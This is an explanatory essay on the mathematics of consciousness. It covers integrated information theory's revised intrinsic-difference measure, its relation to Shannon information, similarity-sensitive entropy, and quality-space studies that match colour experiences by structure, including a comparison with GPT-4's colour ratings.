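Mayner and colleagues consider systems in which one favoured next state has probability p and all the others are equally likely. Larger systems can score higher at a lower p. With three units, the highest score is 1 ibit, at p = 1/2. With ten units it is 2 ibits, at p = 1/4, and with a hundred it is 4.4 ibits, at p of about 0.046. Under the earlier rule, a deterministic system of a hundred units could have had 100 ibits.

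The revision reverses some earlier results. The amount for the four reliable units falls from 4 ibits to zero, and adding the noisy unit now raises it to 0.74 instead of lowering it. The coin counters are deterministic, so their φs also falls to zero. In another earlier example, treating two units as one larger unit raised φs when a certain probability in the system was 0.05. Under the new rule, it raises φs only when that probability exceeds 0.096.

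Other results still hold. Mayner and colleagues redid the calculation for a densely connected six-unit system from the 2023 paper. The system is still a complex at the original noise level, and differentiation limits its φs only when the units are fairly reliable.

The revised theory no longer matches Shannon's on noiseless selections. For Shannon, the alternatives are the other symbols the source could have sent, so a channel that copies every symbol perfectly is ideal. In the revised theory, the alternatives are the other states the system could enter from its present one, and a perfect copier has no alternatives because its present state determines its next.

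This raises the question of whether brains have enough indeterminism. Albantakis and colleagues had written that neurons may interact almost deterministically when background conditions are well controlled. Mayner and colleagues reply that alternatives can also arise at a larger scale, because many detailed arrangements of a group of neurons count as the same overall state but can lead to different results. But if the details are fixed and their effects are deterministic, only one next state is really possible. The others are possible only relative to a description that omits the details, so the theory has to explain why that description belongs to the system and not to an observer.

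### How different is this from Shannon information?

In *Shannon information and integrated information*, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024) describe Shannon information as correlational, extrinsic and generic, and integrated information as causal, intrinsic and specific. They add that Shannon information has no internal structure and that adding independent parts increases it.

The criticism that Shannon information is generic applies to entropy and mutual information, which are averages, but not to surprisal. Reports from the same weather station carry 3 bits for snow and 1 bit for dry weather. In their own supplement, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi describe the best code as giving a symbol of probability p about log(1/p) binary digits, an amount specific to that symbol. IIT has itself used a surprisal for differentiation since 2026.

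Whether a measure captures correlation or causation also depends less on its formula than on the probabilities put into it. *Qualia*, for example, applied relative entropy to probabilities calculated by imposing every possible state on a system. In *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024) use log2(p/q), which information theorists call pointwise mutual information, to measure how strongly a stimulus triggers a brain state. They consider the result causal because they weight all possible stimuli equally instead of using observed frequencies.

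The point about independent parts is sound, but the new formula does not explain it. Eight independent, noiseless wires have an intrinsic difference of 8 ibits, as additivity predicts. The camera chip scores zero because of the cuts, which the theory already used when its measure was relative entropy.

The largest difference is that entropy, however it is calculated, does not describe a state's structure, meaning its parts and the relations between them. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi use this difference to explain meaning. They imagine two people whose brain states correspond one to one, so that whenever one thinks "gnat", the other thinks "tang". The mutual information between their brain states could be perfect, but they would not understand each other. In IIT, people communicate meaning only if a message produces similar structures in both of them.

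IIT uses "meaning" in a special sense, in which the meaning of an experience is how it feels. The conspirators' queen of hearts means "leave tonight" because they agreed on it, regardless of how either of them feels on seeing the card. IIT adds an account of felt meaning to Shannon's theory, but it does not explain ordinary meaning, which Shannon left out.

### Could a grid of logic gates be conscious?

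Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, argued on his blog in 2014 that very simple systems can have an enormous Φ. One example is a flat grid of XOR gates, each of which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. Such a grid does nothing that anyone would call intelligent, yet a big enough one would have a higher Φ than a human brain. Aaronson considered it obvious that the grid is not conscious, and concluded that the theory is wrong to count it as conscious.

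Tononi rejected the intuition and accepted that the grid would be conscious. Parts of the visual cortex have a grid-like arrangement, and he suggested that they produce the experience of empty space, such as when someone stares at a blank wall. Later calculations also gave this kind of arrangement a high Φ. Albantakis and colleagues found a Φ of 11,452 for six units in a dense lattice with more than 1.5 million relations, compared with 7.65 for six units connected in a ring.

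The reply gives a reason to think grids contribute to experience in a brain. It does not show that a grid would have experiences on its own, because every grid we know to be involved in experience is connected to the rest of a living brain. Someone who already accepts IIT can extend it to the isolated grid, but Aaronson's example was meant to test whether we should accept the theory.

Under the 2026 revision, a grid of perfectly reliable gates has a φs of zero. This does little to answer Aaronson's objection, because a grid whose gates occasionally made mistakes could still have a positive φs, and it would be strange if those mistakes made the grid conscious.

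### What if physical states are continuous?

Adam Barrett and Pedro Mediano argued in 2019 that Φ is not well defined for physical systems in general. One difficulty is that many physical quantities seem to vary continuously, while the formulas need a finite list of states. IIT 4.0 still assumes finitely many states and separate time steps.

Intrinsic difference is less suited to a continuum than relative entropy, because its value depends on how finely we divide the continuum. Suppose we learn that a random mark on a metre line lies in a particular 25 cm stretch. Relative entropy gives 2 bits, however finely we divide the line. If we divide it into 1 cm cells, the probability of each cell in the stretch rises from 1/100 to 1/25, so the intrinsic difference is 1/25 × log2 4 = 0.08 ibits. With 1 mm cells it is 0.008 ibits, and it approaches zero as the cells shrink.

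The theory has a rule for choosing the cells. Among all the ways to divide a system into units and its history into time steps, the correct one gives the highest φs. Albantakis and colleagues assume that this search can start from the smallest units that can affect other things and be affected by them. Physicists have not established that nature consists of such units, each with finitely many states, but if it does, the objection is much weaker.

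### Do the axioms select one measure?

Tononi and his colleagues hold that the amount of consciousness cannot depend on which formula a researcher prefers, so the axioms should lead to a single measure. The 2020 theorem shows that only intrinsic difference meets its three conditions, but not that those conditions follow from the axioms.

The rule about random alternatives is the least justified step in the derivation. If adding random alternatives left the amount unchanged, the same derivation would give log2(p/q), which is Shannon's measure for a single state. If adding m of them divided the amount by √m, the derivation would give √p × log2(p/q). The axiom that experience exists for its subject does not obviously support one of these rules over the others.

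Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Mechanism Integrated Information* that dividing by m may look arbitrary. They reply that when m random alternatives split a state's probability, the system's power over that state must fall by a factor of m. But this assumes that causal power is proportional to probability, which someone who preferred another rule would dispute.

The same paper also changed the measure to count decreases in probability as well as increases. Suppose a mechanism lowers the probability of one state from 0.9 to 0.5 and raises each of ten others from 0.01 to 0.05. The 2020 formula selects one of the ten and gives 0.12 ibits, while the 2021 version selects the first state and gives 0.42 ibits. IIT 4.0 returned to counting only increases.

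The same axioms led to high scores for deterministic systems in 2023 and to zero in 2026, so they probably did not determine the measure in either year. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi say that the core of the theory has stayed the same while its mathematics is still developing. That is normal for a young theory, and a revised formula does not refute the axioms.

### Does the number add anything to the structure?

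Φ is the sum of the φ values in a structure, so anyone who knows the whole structure can calculate Φ and learns nothing more about the experience from it. Because different structures can have the same Φ, Φ alone does not identify an experience.

A defender could answer that totals are still useful, as a country's population is useful even to someone with a complete list of its inhabitants. φs also determines which units belong to the complex, which the structure cannot do because the complex must be identified before its structure can be described. Without φs, a brain would contain countless overlapping systems, each with its own structure and each a candidate for the subject of experience.

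It is less clear that Φ measures the level of consciousness. In the five-unit example, turning one unit off lowered Φ, although the system was otherwise working normally. If brains behave similarly, Φ will vary with what a person experiences, even while they are fully awake. Albantakis and colleagues describe Φ as the amount of "intrinsic content", which fits this behaviour better.

Nobody can check how much Φ varies in a person, because a full calculation for a brain is infeasible. A system of just six units can have up to 63 distinctions and about 9 × 10^18 relations between those distinctions, and the maximum grows rapidly with each added unit.

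## Can the structure of a state space capture what a count of states misses?

The number of bits in an experience of orange does not show that orange looks more like red than like blue. Nobody can calculate Tononi's cause–effect structures for a whole brain, so researchers who want to describe these similarities ask people which experiences resemble each other and use the answers to draw a map.

### What relabelling leaves unchanged

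Suppose a person can see eight equally likely hues that form a circle, from red through orange, yellow, green, turquoise, blue, violet and pink back to red. The person can also smell eight equally likely odours, no two of which are at all alike. Each hue and each odour carries log2 8 = 3 bits.

The amounts agree because the entropy formula adds one term for each state, and each term depends only on that state's probability. Swapping the names of the states, or their places in the circle, leaves the sum unchanged, even if the probabilities are unequal. If someone sees red half the time, orange a quarter of the time, and green and blue an eighth each, the entropy of their colour experiences is 1.75 bits. If orange and green exchange probabilities, the person now sees mostly red and green, which seems more varied than mostly red and orange, but the entropy is still 1.75 bits.

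Mutual information is equally insensitive to how similar the states are. Suppose two people try to name the eight hues, and both are right half the time. When they are wrong, the first always names the next hue round the circle, such as orange for red, while the second always names the opposite hue, such as turquoise for red. Both sets of answers carry 3 - 1 = 2 bits about the hues, although the second person makes much larger mistakes.

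In 2003 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce blamed this insensitivity for the decline of information theory in psychology, where it had been fashionable in the 1950s and 1960s. The alternatives in Shannon's theory have no structure, so any of them could replace any other. The tones and colours used in psychological experiments resemble one another to different degrees, which affects how people respond. When listeners judge the loudness of a series of tones, for example, each answer correlates strongly with the previous one if the two tones are similar in loudness, and hardly at all if they are very different.

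Luce made an exception for experiments with only two stimuli. Two states have a single difference between them, so a count of states misses hardly any structure. The psychologist Donald Laming gave another reason for the decline. Shannon's results about channel capacity apply to long strings of signals encoded together, but people in experiments usually respond to one stimulus at a time. That problem would remain even if the stimuli had no structure, so Luce's diagnosis is probably only part of the explanation.

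### An entropy that allows for similarity

Ecologists have the same difficulty. A meadow with ten very different plants seems more diverse than one with ten kinds of grass, but if all ten species are equally common, both have an entropy of 3.32 bits. Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold therefore proposed a family of measures that take similarity into account, as Leinster and Meckes (2015) explain in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*. Each pair of states has a similarity between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). In bits, the member of the family that corresponds to Shannon's entropy is

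-Σ p log2 s,

where s is the average similarity between a state and one drawn at random from the space, which may be the same state again. If different states have nothing in common, s equals p and the formula gives Shannon's entropy.

In a hypothetical example, the colours crimson, scarlet and blue are equally likely. The two reds have a similarity of 0.9, and blue has a similarity of 0 to both.

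| Colour | Average similarity (s) | -log2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Crimson | (1 + 0.9 + 0) / 3 = 0.63 | 0.66 bits |
| Scarlet | (0.9 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.63 | 0.66 bits |
| Blue | (0 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.33 | 1.58 bits |
| Average | | 0.97 bits |

Shannon's entropy for three equally likely states is 1.58 bits. The new figure is lower because learning which of the two reds one is seeing adds very little. Learning whether the colour is blue or a red provides 0.92 bits. Two-thirds of the time it is a red, and learning which red then adds 0.07 bits, or 0.05 averaged over all three states.

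Equal probabilities no longer give the highest entropy either. Leinster and Meckes describe a pond with two very similar species of frog and one species of newt. If all three are equally common, two-thirds of the animals are frogs, so a larger share of newts would make the pond more diverse. For the three colours, entropy peaks at 1.04 bits, when blue appears almost half the time.

The measure can also distinguish the eight hues from the eight smells. If each hue has a similarity of 0.5 to its two neighbours and 0 to the others, the hues have an entropy of 2 bits, while the unrelated smells still have 3 bits.

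### What one number still hides

Different patterns of similarity can give the same entropy. Three equally likely colours that all have a similarity of 0.267 to one another also have an entropy of 0.97 bits, although none of them stands apart from the other two as the blue does.

The result also depends on how much weight we give to rare states, which Leinster and Meckes set with a parameter, q. For crimson, scarlet and blue, the amount falls from 1.04 bits when q is zero to 0.66 when q is infinite, and changing q can change which of two sets is more diverse. However, they prove that for any given set of similarities, a single choice of probabilities gives the highest value for every q, and that this highest value is the same for every q.

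*The maximum entropy of a metric space* (2019) replaces the single number with a curve showing a space's maximum entropy at each scale. A metric space is a set of points with distances between them, and the paper assumes that the similarity between points falls exponentially with distance. Stretching every distance by the same factor changes the maximum entropy, and the new value can't be worked out from the original value alone.

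When the colours are equally likely, the same approach distinguishes the two sets of three colours. Doubling every distance squares every similarity, so 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.267 becomes 0.071. The entropy then rises from 0.97 to 1.01 bits for the two reds and the blue, and from 0.97 to 1.39 bits for the evenly spaced colours.

Even a whole entropy curve can miss structure. Suppose there are eight colours, each with a similarity of 0.5 to two others and 0.25 to the remaining five. Joining each colour to the two it most resembles could produce one ring of eight or two rings of four. Both arrangements have an entropy of 1.30 bits, and their entropies remain equal however far we stretch the distances between colours. To tell the arrangements apart, we need to know which colours resemble which, and for eight colours that means 28 pairwise similarities.

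### How to build a quality space

A quality space arranges experiences of one kind so that the more dissimilar two experiences are, the farther apart they sit. *Quality space computations for consciousness* (Fleming and Shea, 2024) describes several ways to collect the data for one. People can rate how similar two stimuli are, pick the odd one out of three, or arrange pictures so that similar ones are close together. The result is a table of how similar the stimuli in each pair are.

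A method called multidimensional scaling then searches for a set of points whose distances match the table, using as few dimensions as possible. Suppose people judge that black and grey differ by 1 unit, grey and white by 1, and black and white by 2. Three points on a line fit these judgments exactly. If every pair differed by 1, the points would have to form a triangle, which needs two dimensions. Four colours that all differed by 1 would need three. The judgments therefore determine how many dimensions the space needs.

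Colours fit a space with three main dimensions: hue, brightness and saturation. Researchers have also built spaces for sounds, smells, faces and emotions, but Fleming and Shea warn that building a space for faces or emotions doesn't show that people compare them by experience alone. The same doubt applies to colours. Someone might rate two samples as similar because they would call both "red".

Relabelling colours doesn't change the number of bits, but it can change their positions in a quality space. If we exchange orange and blue in the table, orange moves to the far side of the circle and no longer lies between red and yellow. A quality space also avoids some of the difficulty of choosing which alternatives to count. Adding a hundred colours to the set changes the number of bits in an experience of orange, but the dissimilarity between orange and red can stay the same.

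### Matching colours without using their names

If two people have colour spaces of the same shape, we might expect to match their colours using the shape alone, without assuming that the same light produces the same experience in both people. Suppose Ann sees three colours, A, B and C, where A and B differ by 1, B and C by 2, and A and C by 3. Bob sees X, Y and Z, where X and Z differ by 1, X and Y by 2, and Y and Z by 3. Only B and X differ by 1 and 2 from the other two colours in their space, so B corresponds to X, which means A corresponds to Z and C to Y.

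Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, did this with 93 colours. They recruited 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who said they were colour-blind, mostly with difficulty telling red from green, and confirmed these reports with an online colour-vision test. The experiment had four stages:

1. Participants rated how different the colours in each pair looked. There were 4,371 possible pairs, including each colour paired with itself, and nobody rated more than 162. The researchers therefore pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time.
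2. For each group, they placed the 93 colours in a space of 20 dimensions so that the distances fitted the ratings.
3. They removed the colour labels and used a method called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport to look for the matching that best preserved the distances. There are about 10^144 ways to pair two sets of 93 colours, so the program made 200 searches from different starting points and kept the best result.
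4. They restored the labels and checked how often each colour matched itself.

They repeated this with 20 random pairs of groups for each comparison. The averages were:

| Groups compared | Correct colour is the best match | Among the best three | Among the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
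| Expected by chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Most errors in matching groups of the same kind were therefore small, such as pairing one shade with a similar one. The method hardly did better than chance at matching typical groups with colour-blind ones. Yet in one such pair, the two tables of distances still had a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.88 for a pair of typical groups. Kawakita and colleagues suggest that the matching failed because reds and greens lie close together in the colour-blind groups' space and far apart in the typical groups' space.

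Counting the samples does not capture this difference. If all 93 colours are equally likely, each carries 6.54 bits for either group. Counting the colours that people can distinguish might show that colour-blind people see fewer, but not that the differences they miss are between reds and greens.

The maps describe groups, so they do not show whether any two individuals agree. If one person in ten had an unusual colour space, each group of 128 would include about a dozen such people, and the group averages could still match. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that mapping one person's colours reliably would take more than 4,000 ratings from that person. They treat a match as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. When it announced the results, the University of Tokyo (2025) called the question of whether people see colours the same way "impossible to answer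 at present".

In a related study, Japanese adults, children aged 3 to 12 in Japan and children aged 6 to 8 in China judged the similarity of colours on a four-level scale. BBC Science Focus' *We finally know whether people see colours differently, scientists say* reports only slight differences with age and little effect of culture. The judgments support the conclusion that children's colour experiences have almost the same structure as adults', which is narrower than the researchers' conclusion that young children experience colours in almost the same way as adults.

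### Is colour space a regular shape?

Matching by structure can fail even with perfect data. If nine hues are evenly spaced around a circle, rotating the circle by any number of places, or reflecting it, leaves the distances between them unchanged. Eighteen matchings therefore fit equally well, but only one pairs every hue with itself. Xu and Kanan (2026) found in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* that 64 times as many searches barely improved the results for such a circle. Adding more evenly spaced hues does not help either, because it increases the number of rotations that preserve the distances.

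Human colour judgments are less regular than HSV, a standard way of specifying colours on computers, which arranges them in a cylinder with hue as the angle. Xu and Kanan measured how much the distances between nine hues changed when they rotated the hues, on a scale where 0 means no change. The change was at most 0.003 in the HSV cylinder but 0.26 in people's judgments. Using those judgments, the program found the correct matching in 62% of runs when it made few searches and in every run when it made many.

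Hues that are evenly spaced on a standard scale do not look evenly spaced to people. Xu and Kanan recommend that experimenters also vary lightness and saturation instead of relying on this unevenness. In tests with image-recognition programs, changing only which nine colours the programs saw reduced serious matching failures from 75% to 2%.

Colour differences may not fit any ordinary geometry. In 2022 Roxana Bujack and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory asked people to compare differences between shades of grey, and the participants judged a large difference to be smaller than the sum of the small steps that made it up. On a line or a smooth curved surface, distances along the shortest path always add up exactly, so a map of colours as points in such a space cannot get both small and large differences right. Chalmers had left open what kind of mathematical space best captures the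 structure of experience, and these results suggest that the familiar kinds are only approximations, even for simple colours.

### Inverted spectra

If a colour space has a symmetry, two people could have different experiences and still make the same judgments. Allen's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* describes a thought experiment, a version of which goes back to John Locke. Ripe tomatoes look to one person the way fresh grass looks to another, and grass looks to the first person the way tomatoes look to the second. Both learned to call tomatoes red and grass green, so neither notices anything odd. A regular circle of eight hues has 16 arrangements that preserve every similarity, so someone could see the hues in any of 15 arrangements other than ours and still make the same judgments as we do.

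In the chapter *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* of *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers describes how such a difference might arise. If someone rewired the connections between a sleeping person's eyes and brain, the person might wake up and say that the sky looked red and the grass yellow. Someone whose brain had been wired that way since birth would have learned to call the sky blue like everyone else. The case shows that people can agree about colour words without having the same experiences. It is consistent with Chalmers's view that systems with the same detailed causal organisation have the same experiences, because the rewiring changes the organisation.

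Several philosophers, including C. L. Hardin and Bernard Harrison, objected that human colour space is too irregular for an inversion to go undetected. The most vivid yellow, for example, is much lighter than the most vivid blue. If someone's experiences of yellow and blue were swapped, lemons would look dark to them and deep blue paint would look light, so their judgments of lightness would reveal the swap. The 0.26 that Xu and Kanan measured for nine hues supports this objection, since rotating people's hues would noticeably change how similar the hues are to one another.

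The objection doesn't rule out small differences between people's experiences. Chalmers notes that there may be nine shades between a dark red and a slightly darker one, with no neighbouring pair distinguishable. Two people's reds could differ by one of these steps without affecting what they say. Experiments with 93 colours are even coarser. When Xu and Kanan matched the 93-colour data, the program always swapped at least one pair of nearly identical colours, so it never matched every colour correctly.

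Chalmers also replies that we can imagine a creature with a symmetrical colour space and ask whether its experiences could be inverted. If they could, structure does not in general determine the character of experience, even if human colour space is too irregular for an inversion.

Irregularity prevents us from rearranging the experiences we already have, but someone might instead experience colours that none of us has ever seen, in the same irregular arrangement. The colour in the place of yellow would be light, the one in the place of blue would be dark, and all the similarities would be the same, so an experiment that collects only similarities could not detect the unfamiliar colours. Chalmers allows for colours he cannot experience when he imagines people whose experiences are intermediate between his and those of a person with an inverted spectrum.

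### Newman's objection

A purely structural description faces a more general problem. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that we would then know almost nothing about it, because any collection with enough things in it has any structure we like.

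Eight coins lying in a heap can be given the same structure as the eight hues without being moved. We match each coin to a different hue and call two coins "neighbours" if their hues are next to each other on the circle. The same can be done with any eight things, so if all we know about eight states is that some relation arranges them in a circle, we know only that there are eight of them, which we already knew from the 3 bits.

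One reply is to specify the relation. In a quality space, two experiences are close together if they feel alike to the person who has them, and the coins are not alike in that way. This works, but the description is no longer purely structural, because it depends on felt similarity, a relation we understand only because we have experiences. Someone who had never had an experience could learn the shape of the space without learning what it represents.

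In physical systems, causes and effects can narrow down which relations count. Calling two coins neighbours has no effect, so the coins do not realise the circle under Chalmers's causal criterion. But a knob with eight positions that turns a weather vane to eight directions does realise it, because each position has its own effect and neighbouring positions produce neighbouring directions. A causal criterion therefore excludes Newman's invented relations, but it still gives the knob the same structure as a circle of hues, and nobody would conclude from this alone that the knob experiences colours.

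Language models provide a less artificial example. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures of humans and large language models*, GPT-4's colour similarity ratings matched those of people with typical colour vision when the two sets were aligned without using labels. Colour-blind people's ratings matched neither set well, with only 1.08% of colours matched correctly to GPT-4's and 7.53% to those of typical participants. By this measure, GPT-4 resembles people with typical colour vision more than colour-blind people do.

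Kawakita and colleagues do not conclude that language models see colours, and Allen uses the same example to argue against inferring shared experience from shared structure. A structuralist could answer that the model reproduces only people's judgments about colours, and that its internal states may be structured differently. That answer is reasonable, but it means that similarity judgments alone cannot show the structure of anyone's experience.

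### Colours and tastes

Chalmers points out that one person's experiences of colour and of taste might each fit a simple space of three or four dimensions, even though tasting something is nothing like seeing a colour. If the two spaces had exactly the same shape, shape alone could not explain the difference.

He suggests that the spaces may look alike only because we have isolated them from everything else. In visual experience, colours fill regions, meet at edges and occur in many places at once. Tastes have no such detailed layout. If we include these relations, the spaces may no longer have the same shape.

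A wider space can also remove symmetries. Suppose the feeling of warmth resembles orange most, and other hues less the further they are from orange. Of the 16 arrangements that preserve the similarities within a regular circle of eight hues, only the original and its mirror image across the line through orange also preserve the similarities to warmth. If a sour taste resembles yellow most, the mirror image fails too, leaving only the original. Kawakita and colleagues make the same general point, that an experience becomes easier to identify as we include more of its relations, and propose collecting similarities both within and between the senses.

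Not every additional relation helps in this way. The layout of the visual field distinguishes colours from tastes, but it doesn't rule out an inversion of the hues. Rotating all the hues in the field by the same amount would leave every edge in place. Only relations that distinguish some hues from others can reduce the number of possible arrangements.

Fleming and Shea doubt that all experiences belong to one space. Two objects may be similar in colour and in size, but the colour of one does not obviously resemble the size of the other to any particular degree. People do compare some different kinds of experience, such as sounds and shapes. If they cannot do so consistently, the wider space consists of separate spaces side by side, each with the symmetries it had on its own. Fleming and Shea call for experiments on how consistent these comparisons are.

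Chalmers suspects that visual colour information could have appeared in experience only with roughly the character that colours actually have, though he does not know how to argue for this. Even if he is right, structure might determine the character of an experience without being all there is to the experience. Chalmers thinks that experiences have an intrinsic nature "not exhausted by their location in an information space".

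### What structuralists can answer

Structuralism about experience denies this, holding that an experience of red is an experience of red entirely because of its relations to other experiences. For a structuralist, no one could experience unfamiliar colours in exactly our arrangement, because colours with the same relations are the same colours.

A perfectly regular space is harder for a structuralist to account for. On a regular circle, every hue has the same pattern of relations, so the relations do not explain why one hue is red and another is green. Human colour space is irregular, which helps the structuralist. If each colour has a unique pattern of relations, that pattern can be used to identify it.

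Structuralists can also use Chalmers's explanation of why people say colours have indescribable qualities against his claim that experience has an intrinsic nature. If access to a location in a colour space is enough to produce such reports, we would expect people to make them even if colours were nothing more than locations. This weakens the reports as evidence for an intrinsic nature, but it does not refute Chalmers, who thinks we know that nature directly, by having experiences, rather than from what people say about them.

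Researchers can study the structure of experience without taking sides on this. In 2021 the philosophers Sascha Fink, Lukas Kob and Holger Lyre proposed using structure to find which of the brain activity that accompanies an experience underlies it. On their proposal, activity can underlie an experience only if its structure mirrors that of the experience. Fleming and Shea give an example from colour vision. Researchers can tell which colour a person is seeing from activity in either of two visual areas, V1 and V4, so both carry information about colour. But colours that look alike produce similar patterns of activity only in V4, which suggests that V4 is part of the basis of colour experience and V1 is not.

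The example shows a practical advantage of structure over amounts of information, but it does not answer Newman. A match between the structures of V4 activity and experience would not explain why that activity feels like anything. A study by Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels has the same limitation. According to Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains*, they recorded brain activity as 15 people looked at reds, greens and yellows, and found responses similar enough across people to predict which colour someone was seeing. Bartels said the results cannot show how it feels to see red.

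In *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, Kleiner (2024) criticises the assumption that brain activity must preserve the structure of experience, but thinks the method could still be useful if the assumption holds only in part. He also argues that structural theories would be easier to test. There are at least 39 theories of consciousness, and most aim to explain only whether a state is conscious. A yes/no rule is easy to invent, whereas a theory that has to predict a whole pattern of similarities can be wrong in many more ways. Kleiner knows of only two theories that define spaces with this kind of structure, one of which is integrated information theory, and neither has yet fully linked its spaces to those that psychologists measure.

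### Does the whole space affect each experience?

Structuralism predicts that losing one kind of experience would change others. If an experience of red consists in its relations to all the other colours, someone who permanently lost the ability to experience blue should no longer experience red in quite the same way, even when no blue is in sight.

Fleming and Shea distinguish this "whole-structure" view from a more modest one, on which people experience only the relations between things they are experiencing at the time. They compare the modest view to a thermometer, which gives a reading on a scale without displaying the rest of the scale. The whole-structure view is more like the blue dot on a phone's map, which shows where the user is in relation to everything else on the screen. On this view, a creature that could only ever experience one flash of light would not experience it as having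 any particular colour.

The modest view fits the ordinary impression that red would look the same whatever else we could see, and it does not require structuralism. The whole-structure view would give unexperienced alternatives a role in experience, as Tononi does. But they would matter because of how similar they are to the actual experience, so their number and probabilities would still describe only part of that role.

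Fleming and Shea suggest testing the two views by using brain stimulation or training to change part of the brain's space of activity patterns, then looking for effects on experiences elsewhere in the space. Suppose training someone to distinguish more shades of blue changed their judgments about reds. This would be hard to explain if only current experiences mattered. But it might be difficult to tell whether the reds looked different or the person had started to compare colours in a new way.

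### Using a map and a few bits together

A spoken report carries very little information compared with the experience itself, but Kleiner describes how structure could make up for this. A hiker with a map can find their position from the angles between three landmarks, which take only a few bits to record, and can then read the surrounding hills and paths off the map. Similarly, if researchers already had a map of a person's possible experiences, a short report might be enough to locate the current one.

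Picking out one of the 93 colours takes 6.54 bits if they are equally likely, with or without a map of their similarities. With the map, a researcher who knows which colour was picked can also look up how similar it is to each of the other 92. That extra information comes from the thousands of judgments used to make the map, so the report of the colour still carries only 6.54 bits. The map cannot supply relations that nobody measured, such as how the colour compares with a smell.
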